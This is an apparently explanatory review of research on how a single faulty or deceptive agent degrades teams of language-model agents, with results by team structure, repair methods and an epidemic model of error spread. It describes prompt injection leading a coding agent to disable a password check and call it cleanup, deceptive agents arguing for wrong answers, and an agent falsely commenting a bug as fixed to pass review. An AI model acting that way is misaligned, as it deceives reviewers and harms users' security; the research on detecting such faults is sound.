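# How one faulty agent degrades a team of language-model agents, and how to detect it early

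## Agent teams and the ways a member can fail

A multi-agent system, or team, is a group of AI agents that exchange messages to produce one result, such as a program or a research summary. Each agent runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to follow instructions, write code and hold a conversation. Dividing a job among several agents lets them work in parallel, specialize and check one another's output, but it also means that one agent's error can spread to the others. Researchers study how much such an error reduces the team's performance, whether the other agents catch it or repeat it, and how early an observer can detect the problem.

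*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that worked with a shared database and reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Controlled experiments with faulty members tend to use far smaller teams. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used teams of two to five agents running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

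### What an agent is, and how its output becomes another agent's input

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model in a loop: it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. The model only turns text into text. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the action that the text calls for (running a test, searching the web, sending a message) and feeds the outcome back as more text. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that is more useful for tracing faults, because a fault can arise in any of its three parts: a prompt that sets the agent's starting state, a conversation record that holds its current state, and a set of actions, such as using tools.

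In the harness built for the experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), each agent has its own conversation with the model and can't see another agent's reasoning or chat history. Agents exchange information only through a messaging tool or files in a shared folder. A message waits in the recipient's queue until its turn, when the harness adds it to the text that the recipient's model reads. The model then writes its next step based on all of that text.

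The recipient gets a conclusion without the work behind it. If a coder writes "the parser handles empty files", the tester can't tell from that sentence whether the coder ran that case or assumed it, and can find out only by using a step to check. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that today's agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, with a defined request and response, but stumble when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers. An agent that treats a teammate like a tool may expect its claims to be right, when they sometimes need checking.

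Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that an agent typically accepts a flawed message as a valid premise and builds on it. This step is adoption, in which the agent uses a wrong claim from a message as its own premise or conclusion. "Typically" is a risk analyst's judgement here, not a measured rate.

### Structures, debates and votes

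The structure of a team, also called its topology, is the pattern of who receives whose messages. Huang and colleagues borrow three patterns from management science. In a chain, messages run one way, from an analyst to a coder to a tester, say. In a fully connected group, which they call flat, every agent writes to every other. In a hierarchy, one agent stands above others who may also talk among themselves; their example is a debate system with two debaters and a judge. (Their formal definition of a hierarchy, a tree without loops, does not quite fit this example, because the debaters answer each other.)

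A chain of *n* agents has *n* − 1 one-way links and a fully connected group has *n*(*n* − 1), so five agents have 4 links in a chain and 20 in a fully connected group. In a chain, every later agent has a chance to stop an early error. In a fully connected group, an error or a correction can reach everyone in one step. Many practical teams instead connect their agents through a hub. Srinivasan and colleagues' basic team has one project manager and eight coders, with no direct link between coders. Reid and colleagues point out in their 2025 report that a weak hub is harmful because the agents around it generally cannot see the whole task, so they have little basis for noticing that the manager divided it badly.

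Two cases from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrate how a team's coordination pattern shapes the way it fails. In a chain of forecasting agents, the later stages never checked whether the evidence from upstream had any substance, and the team committed to a confident probability. In a team whose members criticised one another's forecasts, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. One case of each is not enough to estimate how often these failures occur.

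In a debate, agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Suppose three agents get an arithmetic problem. Each solves it alone, and two arrive at 12 and one at 15. The harness then copies each agent's answer and reasoning into the other two agents' inputs and asks all three to answer again. Each agent keeps or changes its number, which completes one round. After a fixed number of rounds, a judge picks an answer or the team votes.

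A majority vote needs no messages between agents. For example, five agents answer separately, simple code counts the matching answers, and any answer with at least three votes wins. This works better for numbers and multiple-choice letters than for programs or essays, where two equally good answers rarely match word for word. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report compares voting to ensemble methods in machine learning, in which the errors of individual models can cancel out. A faulty agent controls only its own vote in this setup, while in a debate it can also change other agents' votes.

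### Four sources of fault

A faulty agent is a member whose outputs are often wrong, whatever the reason. The reasons fall roughly into four kinds, all of which can occur in a coding or research team.

The most ordinary failure is an honest mistake, meaning one that nobody intended. For example, a coding agent writes a loop that skips the last record in a file, and the totals come out slightly low. A hallucination is a fabrication that the model presents as fact. The literature agent in a research team might cite a clinical trial that never took place, complete with a sample size, and the writing agent then puts it in the summary. The line between the two is not sharp, since a call to a library function that does not exist could count as either.

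Hostile behaviour requires someone's intent, though not necessarily the agent's. An attacker may control the agent directly or plant instructions in material it reads (prompt injection). For example, a coding agent might open a web page containing a hidden instruction to disable a password check, follow the instruction, and report the change to the reviewer as code cleanup. Researchers call the worst case a Byzantine agent, a term from distributed computing for one that may behave in any way, including deliberate disruption.

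The last kind of fault occurs in passing messages between agents, and it can happen even when each agent does its job. For example, a coder reports "All tests pass except the three that cover login", but the harness cuts the message at a length limit, and the reviewer reads "All tests pass". A message can also arrive whole but in a format that the next step cannot use. *MASLab* (2025) examined failed runs of AgentVerse, a framework that recruits new agents for each task, with the small model Qwen-2.5-14B. Formatting errors accounted for 53% of the failures on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and 57% of those on the mathematics benchmark MATH.

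Formatting errors are easy to notice because the run ends without an answer. Many other faults are harder to notice. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, found that erroneous runs often finish without any hard error signal. Even a visible symptom does not identify the source of a fault. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework, links task derailment, in which the team drifts away from its goal, to hallucination, two forms of prompt injection and the poisoning of an agent's stored memory. The remedy depends on the source. Asking the agent again may well correct a chance error, but it will do little about an instruction that remains in the agent's memory.

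### Failures that do not belong to one member

Often no single agent is worse than the others, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Agents that run on the same model tend to share its weaknesses, which Reid and colleagues (2025) call monoculture. If three copies of a model all misread the same unit of measurement, for example, they will agree on the wrong dosage. A vote won't expose the error, and removing one copy won't change the result. An error that reaches every agent's input (common exposure) therefore poses a different problem from one that reaches only a single agent's input (localized exposure).

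A team can also fail because of how its work is divided. Srinivasan and colleagues had agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but no program could do both. Nobody tampered with any agent, and all nine members ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for a single agent doing the whole job, with about 30 runs per condition. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about 1 point, so teams do not always do this much worse. The experimenters favour diffusion of responsibility as the explanation. A coder in charge of one module may never run the complete program on patient data, or may see it miss patients and do nothing because the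 problem is outside its assigned task. Combining a written safety specification with one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program closed the gap most reliably.

The most widely used catalogue of such troubles is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They developed it from a close reading of 150 traces, the complete records of a team's run, and then had a language model apply it to a larger set, 1,642 traces from seven frameworks by the count in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

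- System design issues, with somewhat over 40% of the failures. Agents disobey the task specification, repeat finished steps, lose the conversation history or do not know when to stop.
- Inter-agent misalignment, with roughly a third. Agents withhold information, ignore a colleague's input, fail to ask for clarification or act against their own stated reasoning.
- Task verification, with the remainder. The team stops too early, or checks its result incompletely or wrongly.

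Few of these modes point to a bad agent. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, a supervisor agent has to log in to a service through a phone agent. The phone agent does not pass on the required username format, and the supervisor does not ask, keeps using the wrong format and gives up. Either agent could have prevented the failure with one sentence. Missing information can also look the same whether the sender withheld it, the receiver ignored it, or the system lost part of the history. Fixing the problem does not always require changing the model. Two separate revisions of ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, raised its success rate by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points with the same model.

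The taxonomy reflects the systems it came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a study of agents that act for different owners, notes that three of the modes require a shared process and do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. One of the three is step repetition, the most frequent mode in Cemri and colleagues' data.

Experts do not always agree on where a run went wrong, either. Some benchmarks label each failed run with one decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) tested the assumption of a single decisive error by giving 289 runs to three experienced AI engineers, who marked every step they considered a cause of failure. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one marked 56.1%. Much of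 the disagreement arose because the engineers had different ideas of what the team should have done. For example, an engineer who expects a web search first will fault an agent that began by writing code, while another will see no error until a later step.

### Fault injection

It is hard to tell afterward which agent caused a failure, so experimenters often create the fault themselves. This is called fault injection, which means deliberately putting an error into an agent or a message and measuring the effect. Huang and colleagues use two methods, AutoTransform and AutoInject. In AutoTransform, a language model reads an agent's profile, lists ways the role could go wrong without others noticing, and rewrites the profile so that the agent keeps its function but makes such errors. AutoInject changes the agent's outgoing messages instead of its profile. One setting controls the probability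 that a message gets an error, and another controls the share of its lines or sentences that are corrupted. The defaults are 1.0 and 0.2, so a 50-line program from the chosen agent arrives with about ten bad lines.

Neither method perfectly reproduces a natural fault. An agent with a rewritten profile resembles a compromised agent, but the amount of error it introduces is uncertain. With GPT-3.5, some of these agents failed to make the errors specified in their new profile. AutoInject introduces a known amount of error, but the agent that wrote the message still works properly and may correct the text if it comes back for revision, which a hostile agent would not do.

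Either way, the result means little without a comparison. A team that solves 60% of its tasks with a saboteur on board may have solved only 65% without one. The experimenter therefore runs the same team on the same tasks twice, with and without the fault, and keeps everything else fixed. The damage is the difference

*D* = *S*(without fault) − *S*(with fault),

where *S* is the team's score. In the example *D* is 5 points, not 40. Huang and colleagues corrupt one agent at a time and do not tell the others. They also set the models' temperature, which governs the randomness in the choice of words, to zero. Where randomness remains, the experimenter has to repeat the runs, and small samples mislead easily. On a pass-or-fail task with a success rate near one half, 30 runs per condition leave a standard error of about 13 points on *D*, enough to swamp many real effects. A run by a single agent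 is a useful third condition, because it tells whether the damaged team still beats having no team.

The great advantage of injecting faults is that the experimenter knows the cause of the failure. *Aegis* (2025) used injection to produce 9,533 labelled runs covering all 14 MAST modes. Three experts who did not know the labels then classified the root error in a sample of runs. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. In and colleagues' engineers agreed far less, but they had the harder task of marking every harmful step in a long record rather than naming the type of an error. Part of the difference probably also comes from the faults themselves. Injected errors tend to be more clear-cut than natural ones, so a detector that finds them may do worse on the failures that arise in ordinary work.

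## How much damage one faulty member does in different team structures

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of how the links between agents affect a team's safety. It varied the number of faulty agents and their place in the network, but did not test jobs such as programming or translation. Huang and colleagues tested such jobs by putting one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems. On a scale from 0 to 100, the team's score fell by an average of 23.7 points in a chain, 10.5 in a flat team and 5.5 in a hierarchy. Each average covers two models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) and both methods of creating the fault: AutoTransform, which rewrites an agent's profile, and AutoInject, which corrupts its messages.

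Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found in *When Messages Go Wrong* that hierarchies did as badly as chains, and that flat teams did far better than either. The two results are compatible because the studies define "hierarchy" differently and put the fault in different places.

### Six systems with one faulty agent

Huang and colleagues chose two systems for each structure. MetaGPT imitates a software company in which work passes from a product manager down to a test engineer, and Self-collaboration passes work from an analyst to a coder to a tester. In Camel, a "user" agent instructs an "assistant", and in SPP a single model plays several personas who talk to one another. MAD is the debate system with two debaters and a judge, and AgentVerse's recruits include a planner, a solver and a critic. The table gives their scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, using GPT-3.5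 and AutoInject's default of 20% wrong lines.

| System | Structure | Agents | Faulty member | Score without fault | Score with fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | chain | 5 | code engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 |
| Self-collaboration | chain | 3 | coder | 76.2 | 40.9 |
| Camel | flat | 2 | assistant | 62.2 | 29.3 |
| SPP | flat | 2 to 5 | programmer | 65.2 | 34.8 |
| MAD | hierarchy | 3 | debater | 62.2 | 53.7 |
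| AgentVerse | hierarchy | 4 | solver | 72.6 | 49.4 |

On this test, the hierarchy's good result comes mostly from MAD. AgentVerse, the other hierarchical system, lost 23.2 points, the same as MetaGPT, although AgentVerse started from a higher score. The two flat systems lost slightly more than the two chains.

The overall ranking also uses three other tests: 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. Self-collaboration and SPP only write code, so on these tests MetaGPT is the only chain and Camel, a team of two, is the only flat team. The ranking therefore compares particular frameworks as much as structures. Still, the hierarchy did best fairly consistently, losing 3.8 to 7.0 points across the four combinations of model and method, while the chain lost 17 to 37. In further runs with Llama-3.1-70B, the hierarchy again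 lost least, though the chain and the flat team swapped places in the ranking under AutoInject.

Huang and colleagues attribute the lead to what the top agent receives. In MAD, the judge reads two answers to the same question, one of them from a healthy debater. The tester in Self-collaboration receives only the faulty coder's program.

This protection requires a sound agent at the top, and Huang and colleagues never corrupted the judge in the main runs. In a separate test, they applied AutoTransform to the agents that assign work. Camel scored 25.3 on code with a faulty user agent, against 29.3 with a faulty assistant. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager, against 26.8 with a faulty engineer. Planning errors seem harder to undo than errors in the work itself, but these gaps are small.

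A more direct comparison used two teams of four agents. One was a star, in which a leader coordinates three workers, and the other was a fully connected group. On the arithmetic test, the star lost 6 and 8 points under the two methods, and the fully connected group lost 8 and 12. The star therefore lost less, but only by one question out of 50 under the first method and two under the second.

### Which errors do the most damage

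Code scores fell most, by an average of 22.6 points, followed by arithmetic (9.9), comparing answers (5.4) and translation (4.7). Huang and colleagues attribute this to the rigour that code demands. The scoring probably contributes too, because a program with one wrong line can fail outright, while the translation metric gives partial credit for similarity to a reference text. The metric may also fail to detect a fault. When AutoTransform turned a lone GPT-3.5 agent into a faulty translator, the agent's score stayed at 68.42.

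A team with a faulty member did worse than one healthy agent. With GPT-3.5, the single agent averaged 48.0 over the four tasks, the healthy team 52.8, and the team with a faulty member between 43 and 44. But when the single agent was itself faulty, its score fell further than a team's did. Under AutoInject, a lone GPT-3.5 programmer fell from 58.4 to 15.2 on the code test, while the teams fell from 64.7 to about 39.

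A more capable model also does more damage as the faulty agent. AutoTransform lowered the GPT-3.5 teams' scores by 11.4 points and the GPT-4o teams' scores by 18.2. AutoInject, for which GPT-3.5 wrote the errors in both cases, lowered them by 12.1 and 11.3 points.

On code, the experimenters also varied how many of the faulty agent's messages contained errors, and how many lines in each of those messages were wrong. In two of the settings, 12% of all its lines were wrong. The six GPT-3.5 teams averaged 47.5 when 60% of its messages had errors in 20% of their lines, and 53.8 when 20% of its messages had errors in 60% of their lines. Spreading the errors over more messages did more harm, apparently because the other agents ask for a correction when a message has many errors. This only helps up to a point. When every message had errors, raising the share of wrong lines from 20% to 60% lowered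 the average from about 39 to 23.

Huang and colleagues define a semantic error as one that is logically sound and syntactically correct but is irrelevant or fails to do what the instruction asked. They define a syntactic error as one that violates logical or factual correctness in its context, which is broader than the usual sense of code that a computer cannot parse. Teams scored about 39 on average with semantic errors and 48 with syntactic ones. Self-collaboration had the largest gap, scoring 40.9 with semantic errors and 75.6 with syntactic ones, because it runs its code through a compiler. SPP and AgentVerse did worse with syntactic errors.

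A false comment can hide an error from review. In one example, the reviewing agent noticed a bug, and the other agent returned the same faulty line with a comment that the bug was fixed. The reviewer then approved the code. Huang and colleagues report that such comments can mislead all six systems.

Some injected errors improved the result. In one Camel run, a function for Fibonacci numbers already returned 0 where it should have returned 1. AutoInject added another error just below, the other agent asked for a correction, and the new version fixed both. In MAD, where the debaters run on the same model and can keep repeating the same arguments, a large error may interrupt the repetition. The largest gain, 12.1%, came when MAD, running on GPT-3.5, compared chatbot answers. Most of the gains occurred on the translation and comparison tests, which have only 100 and 80 items, so some gains may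 be due to chance.

### Repair by Challenger and Inspector

Huang and colleagues tested two repairs that add checking. Challenger changes every agent's profile so that the agent can dispute what the others send. Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects any errors it finds. They tried both on the code test with Self-collaboration and Camel, which represent the two more vulnerable structures.

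AutoTransform lowered Self-collaboration's score from 76.2 to 43.3. Challenger raised it to 70.7, Inspector raised it to 74.4, and using both raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. AutoInject lowered the score to 40.9, and using both raised it to 73.8. The repairs barely changed the healthy team's score, which stayed between 74.6 and 76.8.

These effects are large, given that the change was partly just to the prompt. They suggest that the other agents could already have caught many of the errors, but that their roles did not include checking for them. The results also favour the Inspector, because the coder was the faulty member and the Inspector was always healthy. A faulty Inspector could alter every message in the team, while a faulty coder could not.

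### When the message is damaged instead of the agent

Zhou and colleagues damaged the messages between agents rather than the agents themselves. Their program intercepted a message and dropped it, delayed it past its deadline, replaced it with an old one, removed part of its content or changed its meaning. They carried out more than 29,000 runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models on 100 tasks, such as online shopping, website administration and fixing bugs in software repositories.

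In the chain, a planner instructs a worker. The worker gathers the evidence and sends it to a verifier, who reports to a decision agent. The flat team is the same chain plus a direct link that carries the worker's evidence to the decision agent. In the hierarchy, a supervisor gives a worker the task, receives the evidence and decides.

Across all runs in which a fault took effect, flat teams completed 53.0% of the tasks, chains 3.3% and hierarchies 3.2%. Some tasks were too hard even without a fault, so the share of otherwise successful runs that the fault ruined is a better measure of the damage. That share was about 97% for chains and hierarchies, and between 37% and 62% for flat teams, depending on the model.

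Two choices in the experiment's design widen this gap. First, five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, when the direct link already had a good copy. When messages were lost at that stage, the flat team's success rate was about 66 points higher than the other teams'. When the fault occurred earlier, in the request to the worker or the observations returned by a tool, the difference was under 0.7 points. Second, success could require the expected evidence to arrive as well as a correct answer. In one task about Reddit, the team's answer matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure because the message reached the verifier without three required pieces of evidence.

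That run was also a silent failure: it wasn't immediately rejected or stopped at the fault, but continued and failed later. Silent failures made up 20.7% of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records. The share was 76.2% when part of the content was missing, and zero when the worker's evidence was late or never arrived. An extra link makes up for a missing message more easily than for a misleading one. Flat teams failed much less often than the other structures, but about half of their failures were silent, compared with 18% or 19% for the others.

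A team can sometimes recover from a lost observation by looking again. In the website administration tasks, agents read tables from a site over several steps. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 DeepSeek runs in which a chain or a hierarchy lost one of these observations. A table arrived later in 82 of the runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs in which no table arrived later failed.

### Two meanings of hierarchy

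| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Two debaters under a judge, or a recruited group with a planner, solver and critic | One supervisor and one worker |
| Flat team | Agents that exchange messages in both directions | A chain with an extra link from worker to decision agent |
| Location of the fault | An agent, usually throughout the run | A message between healthy agents |
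| Undamaged second path | In the debate system, through the other debater | In the flat team, through the extra link |

The judge in MAD has two sources, while the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy has only one and so is no better off than the last agent in a chain. The results of both studies therefore support using a structure in which the deciding agent can still get good information without relying on the faulty agent.

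The two kinds of second path don't give the same protection. Zhou and colleagues' extra link carries evidence from the same worker, so it would not help if that worker gets the evidence wrong. MAD has an independent second answer, which should help in both situations, but it uses more compute because two agents have to do the same job.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much the second path matters. They added a check that fetches incoming evidence again if something is wrong with it. When they corrupted only the first delivery, the check raised the chain's successes from 0 to 18 out of 18 runs. When they also corrupted the repeat deliveries, the protected chain failed every time, but the flat team still succeeded every time because of its extra link. When they corrupted that link too, the flat team failed in all 18 runs.

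### Five structures with identical agents

In both studies the agents' roles change along with the links, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of structure. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) instead gave five identical agents the same job and information. In one task, the agents read a person's record and predict whether that person earns more than $50,000. The researchers replaced an agent's answer with a biased one (yes for every man, no for every woman, with a sexist justification) and counted how many later decisions changed. They used Qwen and Gemma models.

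Decisions changed most in chains and in cycles, which are chains whose last agent reports back to the first. With Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a biased answer from the first agent in a chain changed 17% of the later decisions, and one from the fourth agent, just before the final decision, changed 30%. In fully connected groups, few decisions changed until the experimenters biased four of the five agents, and even then only 12% changed with Qwen3-8B. In a star, also with Qwen3-8B, a biased centre changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions, while bias in one, two or three outer agents had almost no effect on the final decision.

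This agrees with Huang and colleagues' findings on faulty managers and supports the idea that independent sources protect a team. But the experiment understates the damage a persistent saboteur would do to a fully connected group. Each replacement lasted one turn, after which the agent answered normally and took part in the final majority vote. In the chain, cycle and star, one agent decided without a vote. Some decisions also changed in the direction opposite to the injected bias, as Gemma-4-26B-A4B's tended to do in chains.

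### One deceptive agent in a Mixture-of-Agents system

Other agents can offset a faulty one only if they know enough to contradict it. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested this with Mixture-of-Agents, a design that arranges agents in layers. Three agents answer a question, three more read those answers and write their own, and an aggregator agent combines the second set into one answer.

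One test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator could not read the passage and had to rely on the other agents' arguments. Healthy agents knew the correct answer and argued for it, while the deceptive agent argued for a wrong answer and against the correct one. When every agent except the aggregator had the whole passage, one deceptive agent in the second layer lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%, with Llama-3.1-70B as the aggregator. When each agent had only its own excerpt, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%, with Mixtral-8x22B as the aggregator. Mixtral alone, without the passage, scored 37.9%.

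The different aggregators explain part of this contrast, but probably not all of it. With divided passages and the Llama aggregator, removing the deceptive agent's contribution raised accuracy by 25.5 points, even though the team also lost that agent's excerpt. The loss with the full passage was only 9.6 points. A research team that gives each agent different documents is in a similar position, since an agent that has not read a document cannot easily dispute a claim about it.

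Wolf and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended requests. An AI judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4, and the score is the share of wins after a correction for length. The healthy system scored 49.2%. With a deceptive Llama-3.1-405B in the second layer, it scored 37.9%, slightly below the 38.1% that Llama-3.1-70B scores alone. A larger aggregator reduced the damage on the reading test but not on AlpacaEval.

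On the reading test with full passages, deceptive agents did more damage in the first layer than in the second, which comes right before the aggregator. Accuracy was 23.2% with three of them in the first layer and 64.2% with three in the second. Wolf and colleagues explain that the deceptive agents in the second layer read truthful answers first, which made their own arguments less misleading. When the experimenters withheld those answers, deception had a stronger effect closer to the aggregator, much as in Chataigner and colleagues' chains.

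Their most effective defence on the reading test, Cluster & Filter, converts each second-layer answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the answers into two groups by similarity, and discards the smaller group. This raised accuracy with divided passages from 44% to 82% and restored the full score on AlpacaEval. With three answers, though, the method will normally discard one even when all of them are sound. If two agents share an error, it is likely to discard the correct answer.

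### Shared records and obedient checkers

Information in a chain of agents can travel by more than one path. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into MetaGPT, Camel and Table-Critic, a system that answers questions about tables, using GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and measured the share of normally successful tasks that each system still completed. When essential information was removed from an agent's output, MetaGPT still completed over 90% of these tasks, because its agents can look up earlier messages in a shared pool. Camel, which has no such pool, completed about 67%.

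The pool helped much less when the plan itself was unworkable. With such a plan, MetaGPT kept 44% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5. Table-Critic, in which a judge checks each answer and sends errors back for repair, kept over 89%. Each system was tested on a different benchmark, so these figures do not isolate the effect of structure, but they are consistent with the success of Challenger and Inspector.

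A checking agent gives little protection if it follows an instruction to trust the agent it checks. Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally, and put errors into that agent's reasoning. The system kept 70.6% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3, but only 6.3% with GPT-5, the stronger model, because GPT-5 followed the instruction while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and questioned the answer. MetaGPT and Camel kept none of their successes under the same kind of instruction.

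Table-Critic also did badly when the user's request was contradictory or vague, keeping 17% to 41% of its successes. MetaGPT kept at most 14%. This kind of fault reaches every agent, so none has an intact version of the task to correct the others with.

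## How an error spreads from agent to agent

Researchers study how an error spreads by following a single wrong claim through a team's messages, because comparing scores with and without a fault shows only how much harm it did. An epidemic model can describe the claim's path, in which an agent can catch the claim from another agent, pass it on and recover from it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted it to small teams, and then tested how far a planted error spreads in six existing frameworks.

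### Adoption and false consensus

In this model, an agent can adopt a wrong claim without stating it. Suppose a message contains the wrong claim that a project needs version 2 of pandas, a data analysis library. A coder that writes "install pandas 2" has adopted the claim, and so has a coder that never mentions the version but calls a function that only version 2 has. An agent that repeats the claim to reject it has not adopted it. A claim can be wrong because it contradicts the facts or because nothing the agent received supports it.

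The coverage *S*(*t*) is the average probability, across all agents, that an agent holds the claim in round *t*. A team reaches false consensus when its coverage stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds in a row, so an error that spreads briefly and then disappears does not count.

Coverage is an average, so 50% could mean either that half the agents adopt the claim in every run or that all of them adopt it in half the runs. The second pattern is more likely when all the agents run on the same model, and it is worse for a team that relies on a majority vote.

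### The update rule

Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*. The propagation rate β is the probability that a message from an agent holding the claim makes a given reader adopt it by the next round. Agent *j* holds the claim with probability *s*ⱼ(*t*), so its message makes the reader adopt the claim with probability β*s*ⱼ(*t*) and fails to with probability 1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*).

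Xie and colleagues assume that messages from different agents act independently. The probability that all of them fail is then the product of the separate probabilities of failure, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

*f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*)),

where *j* runs over the agents whose messages agent *i* reads.

The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it by the next round. Putting the two together gives the update rule:

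*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*))*f*ᵢ(*t*).

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that newly adopts it.

An agent can drop a claim because of forgetting, self-correction or outside checks, and δ combines all three. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar epidemic model and includes quarantined or reset agents in its recovered group. A high recovery rate therefore doesn't prove that agents correct themselves.

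Suppose four agents are fully connected and one starts with the error, with β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. In the first round, each of the other three reads one message containing the error and adopts it with probability 0.37. In the second round, an agent that has not adopted the error may read it in messages from the original agent and the other two. The probability that at least one of these messages leads it to adopt the error is about 0.52. After two rounds, each of the three agents therefore holds the error with probability 0.975 × 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.52, or about 0.69.

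| Round | First agent | Each other agent | Expected number of agents with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 3.03 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 3.58 |

The probabilities level off near 0.97, because a few agents are always dropping the claim before they hear it again.

### When a small error grows

The update rule becomes simpler while the error is still rare. If every *s*ⱼ is small, two messages seldom succeed at once, so *f*ᵢ is roughly β times the sum of the senders' probabilities. Almost every agent is still free of the error, so the factor 1 − *s*ᵢ is close to 1. The rule is then approximately

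*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) ≈ (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + β Σⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*).

How fast an error spreads depends on the links between the agents. The matrix *A* records these links, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 elsewhere. Suppose one agent starts with a token. In every round, each agent gives a copy of all its tokens to everyone who reads its messages, and keeps none. The spectral radius of *A*, written ρ(*A*), is the factor by which the number of tokens grows per round in the long run.

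With four fully connected agents, each token becomes three each round, so ρ(*A*) is 3. In a star with a hub and four outer agents, one token at the hub becomes one at each outer agent, and all four return to the hub in the next round. The number of tokens at the hub grows fourfold every two rounds, or twofold per round on average, so ρ(*A*) is 2.

A rare error therefore grows by a factor of about (1 − δ) + βρ(*A*) per round. This is greater than 1 when

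βρ(*A*) > δ,

which is Xie and colleagues' condition for early growth. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also uses a spectral radius to judge whether hallucinations grow or die out.

In the example, βρ(*A*) is 1.11, far above the δ of 0.025. The growth factor is about 2.09, which matches the first round. By the second round, the approximation gives 4.35 agents with the error, which is more than the team has.

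The condition does little to distinguish such teams. With a δ of 0.025, the error would shrink only if β were below 0.0083, which is one success in 120 messages.

### The one-way chain

In a one-way chain, an error can travel from the first agent to the last even though the condition for growth never holds. The token moves down one agent per round and disappears at the end, so the spectral radius ρ(*A*) is zero however long the chain is, and βρ(*A*) is also zero.

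It did so in Xie and colleagues' own data. They ran teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times per structure, and chose the values of β and δ that best reproduced the coverage.

| Structure | ρ(*A*) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ(*A*) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| Star, links both ways | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

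The update rule works well for the chain. With the fitted values and an error in the first agent, it gives the last agent a 72% chance of holding the error after four rounds and 97% after five. The problem is the growth condition, which describes only long-run behavior. In a one-way chain, no agent sends the error back to the first agent, so the error must eventually fade. But with a δ of 0.005, the first agent's probability of holding it takes about 140 rounds to halve, far longer than the five rounds of the experiment.

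Adding one reply link between two neighbours raises the spectral radius from 0 to 1 and reverses the condition's prediction. Xie and colleagues also tested a chain in which each neighbouring pair had a 30% chance of getting a reply link. Its final coverage was 82%, lower than in the one-way chain.

They don't comment on the zero. They report the difference βρ(*A*) − δ only for a star and a fully connected team, and in their limitations section they describe the condition as a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, are more explicit about a similar threshold. Their theorem requires that every agent can reach every other by some route, so it doesn't cover a one-way chain. They also note that the threshold is separate from whether an error reaches a given agent and how many agents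 it reaches in all.

### What the fitted rates measure

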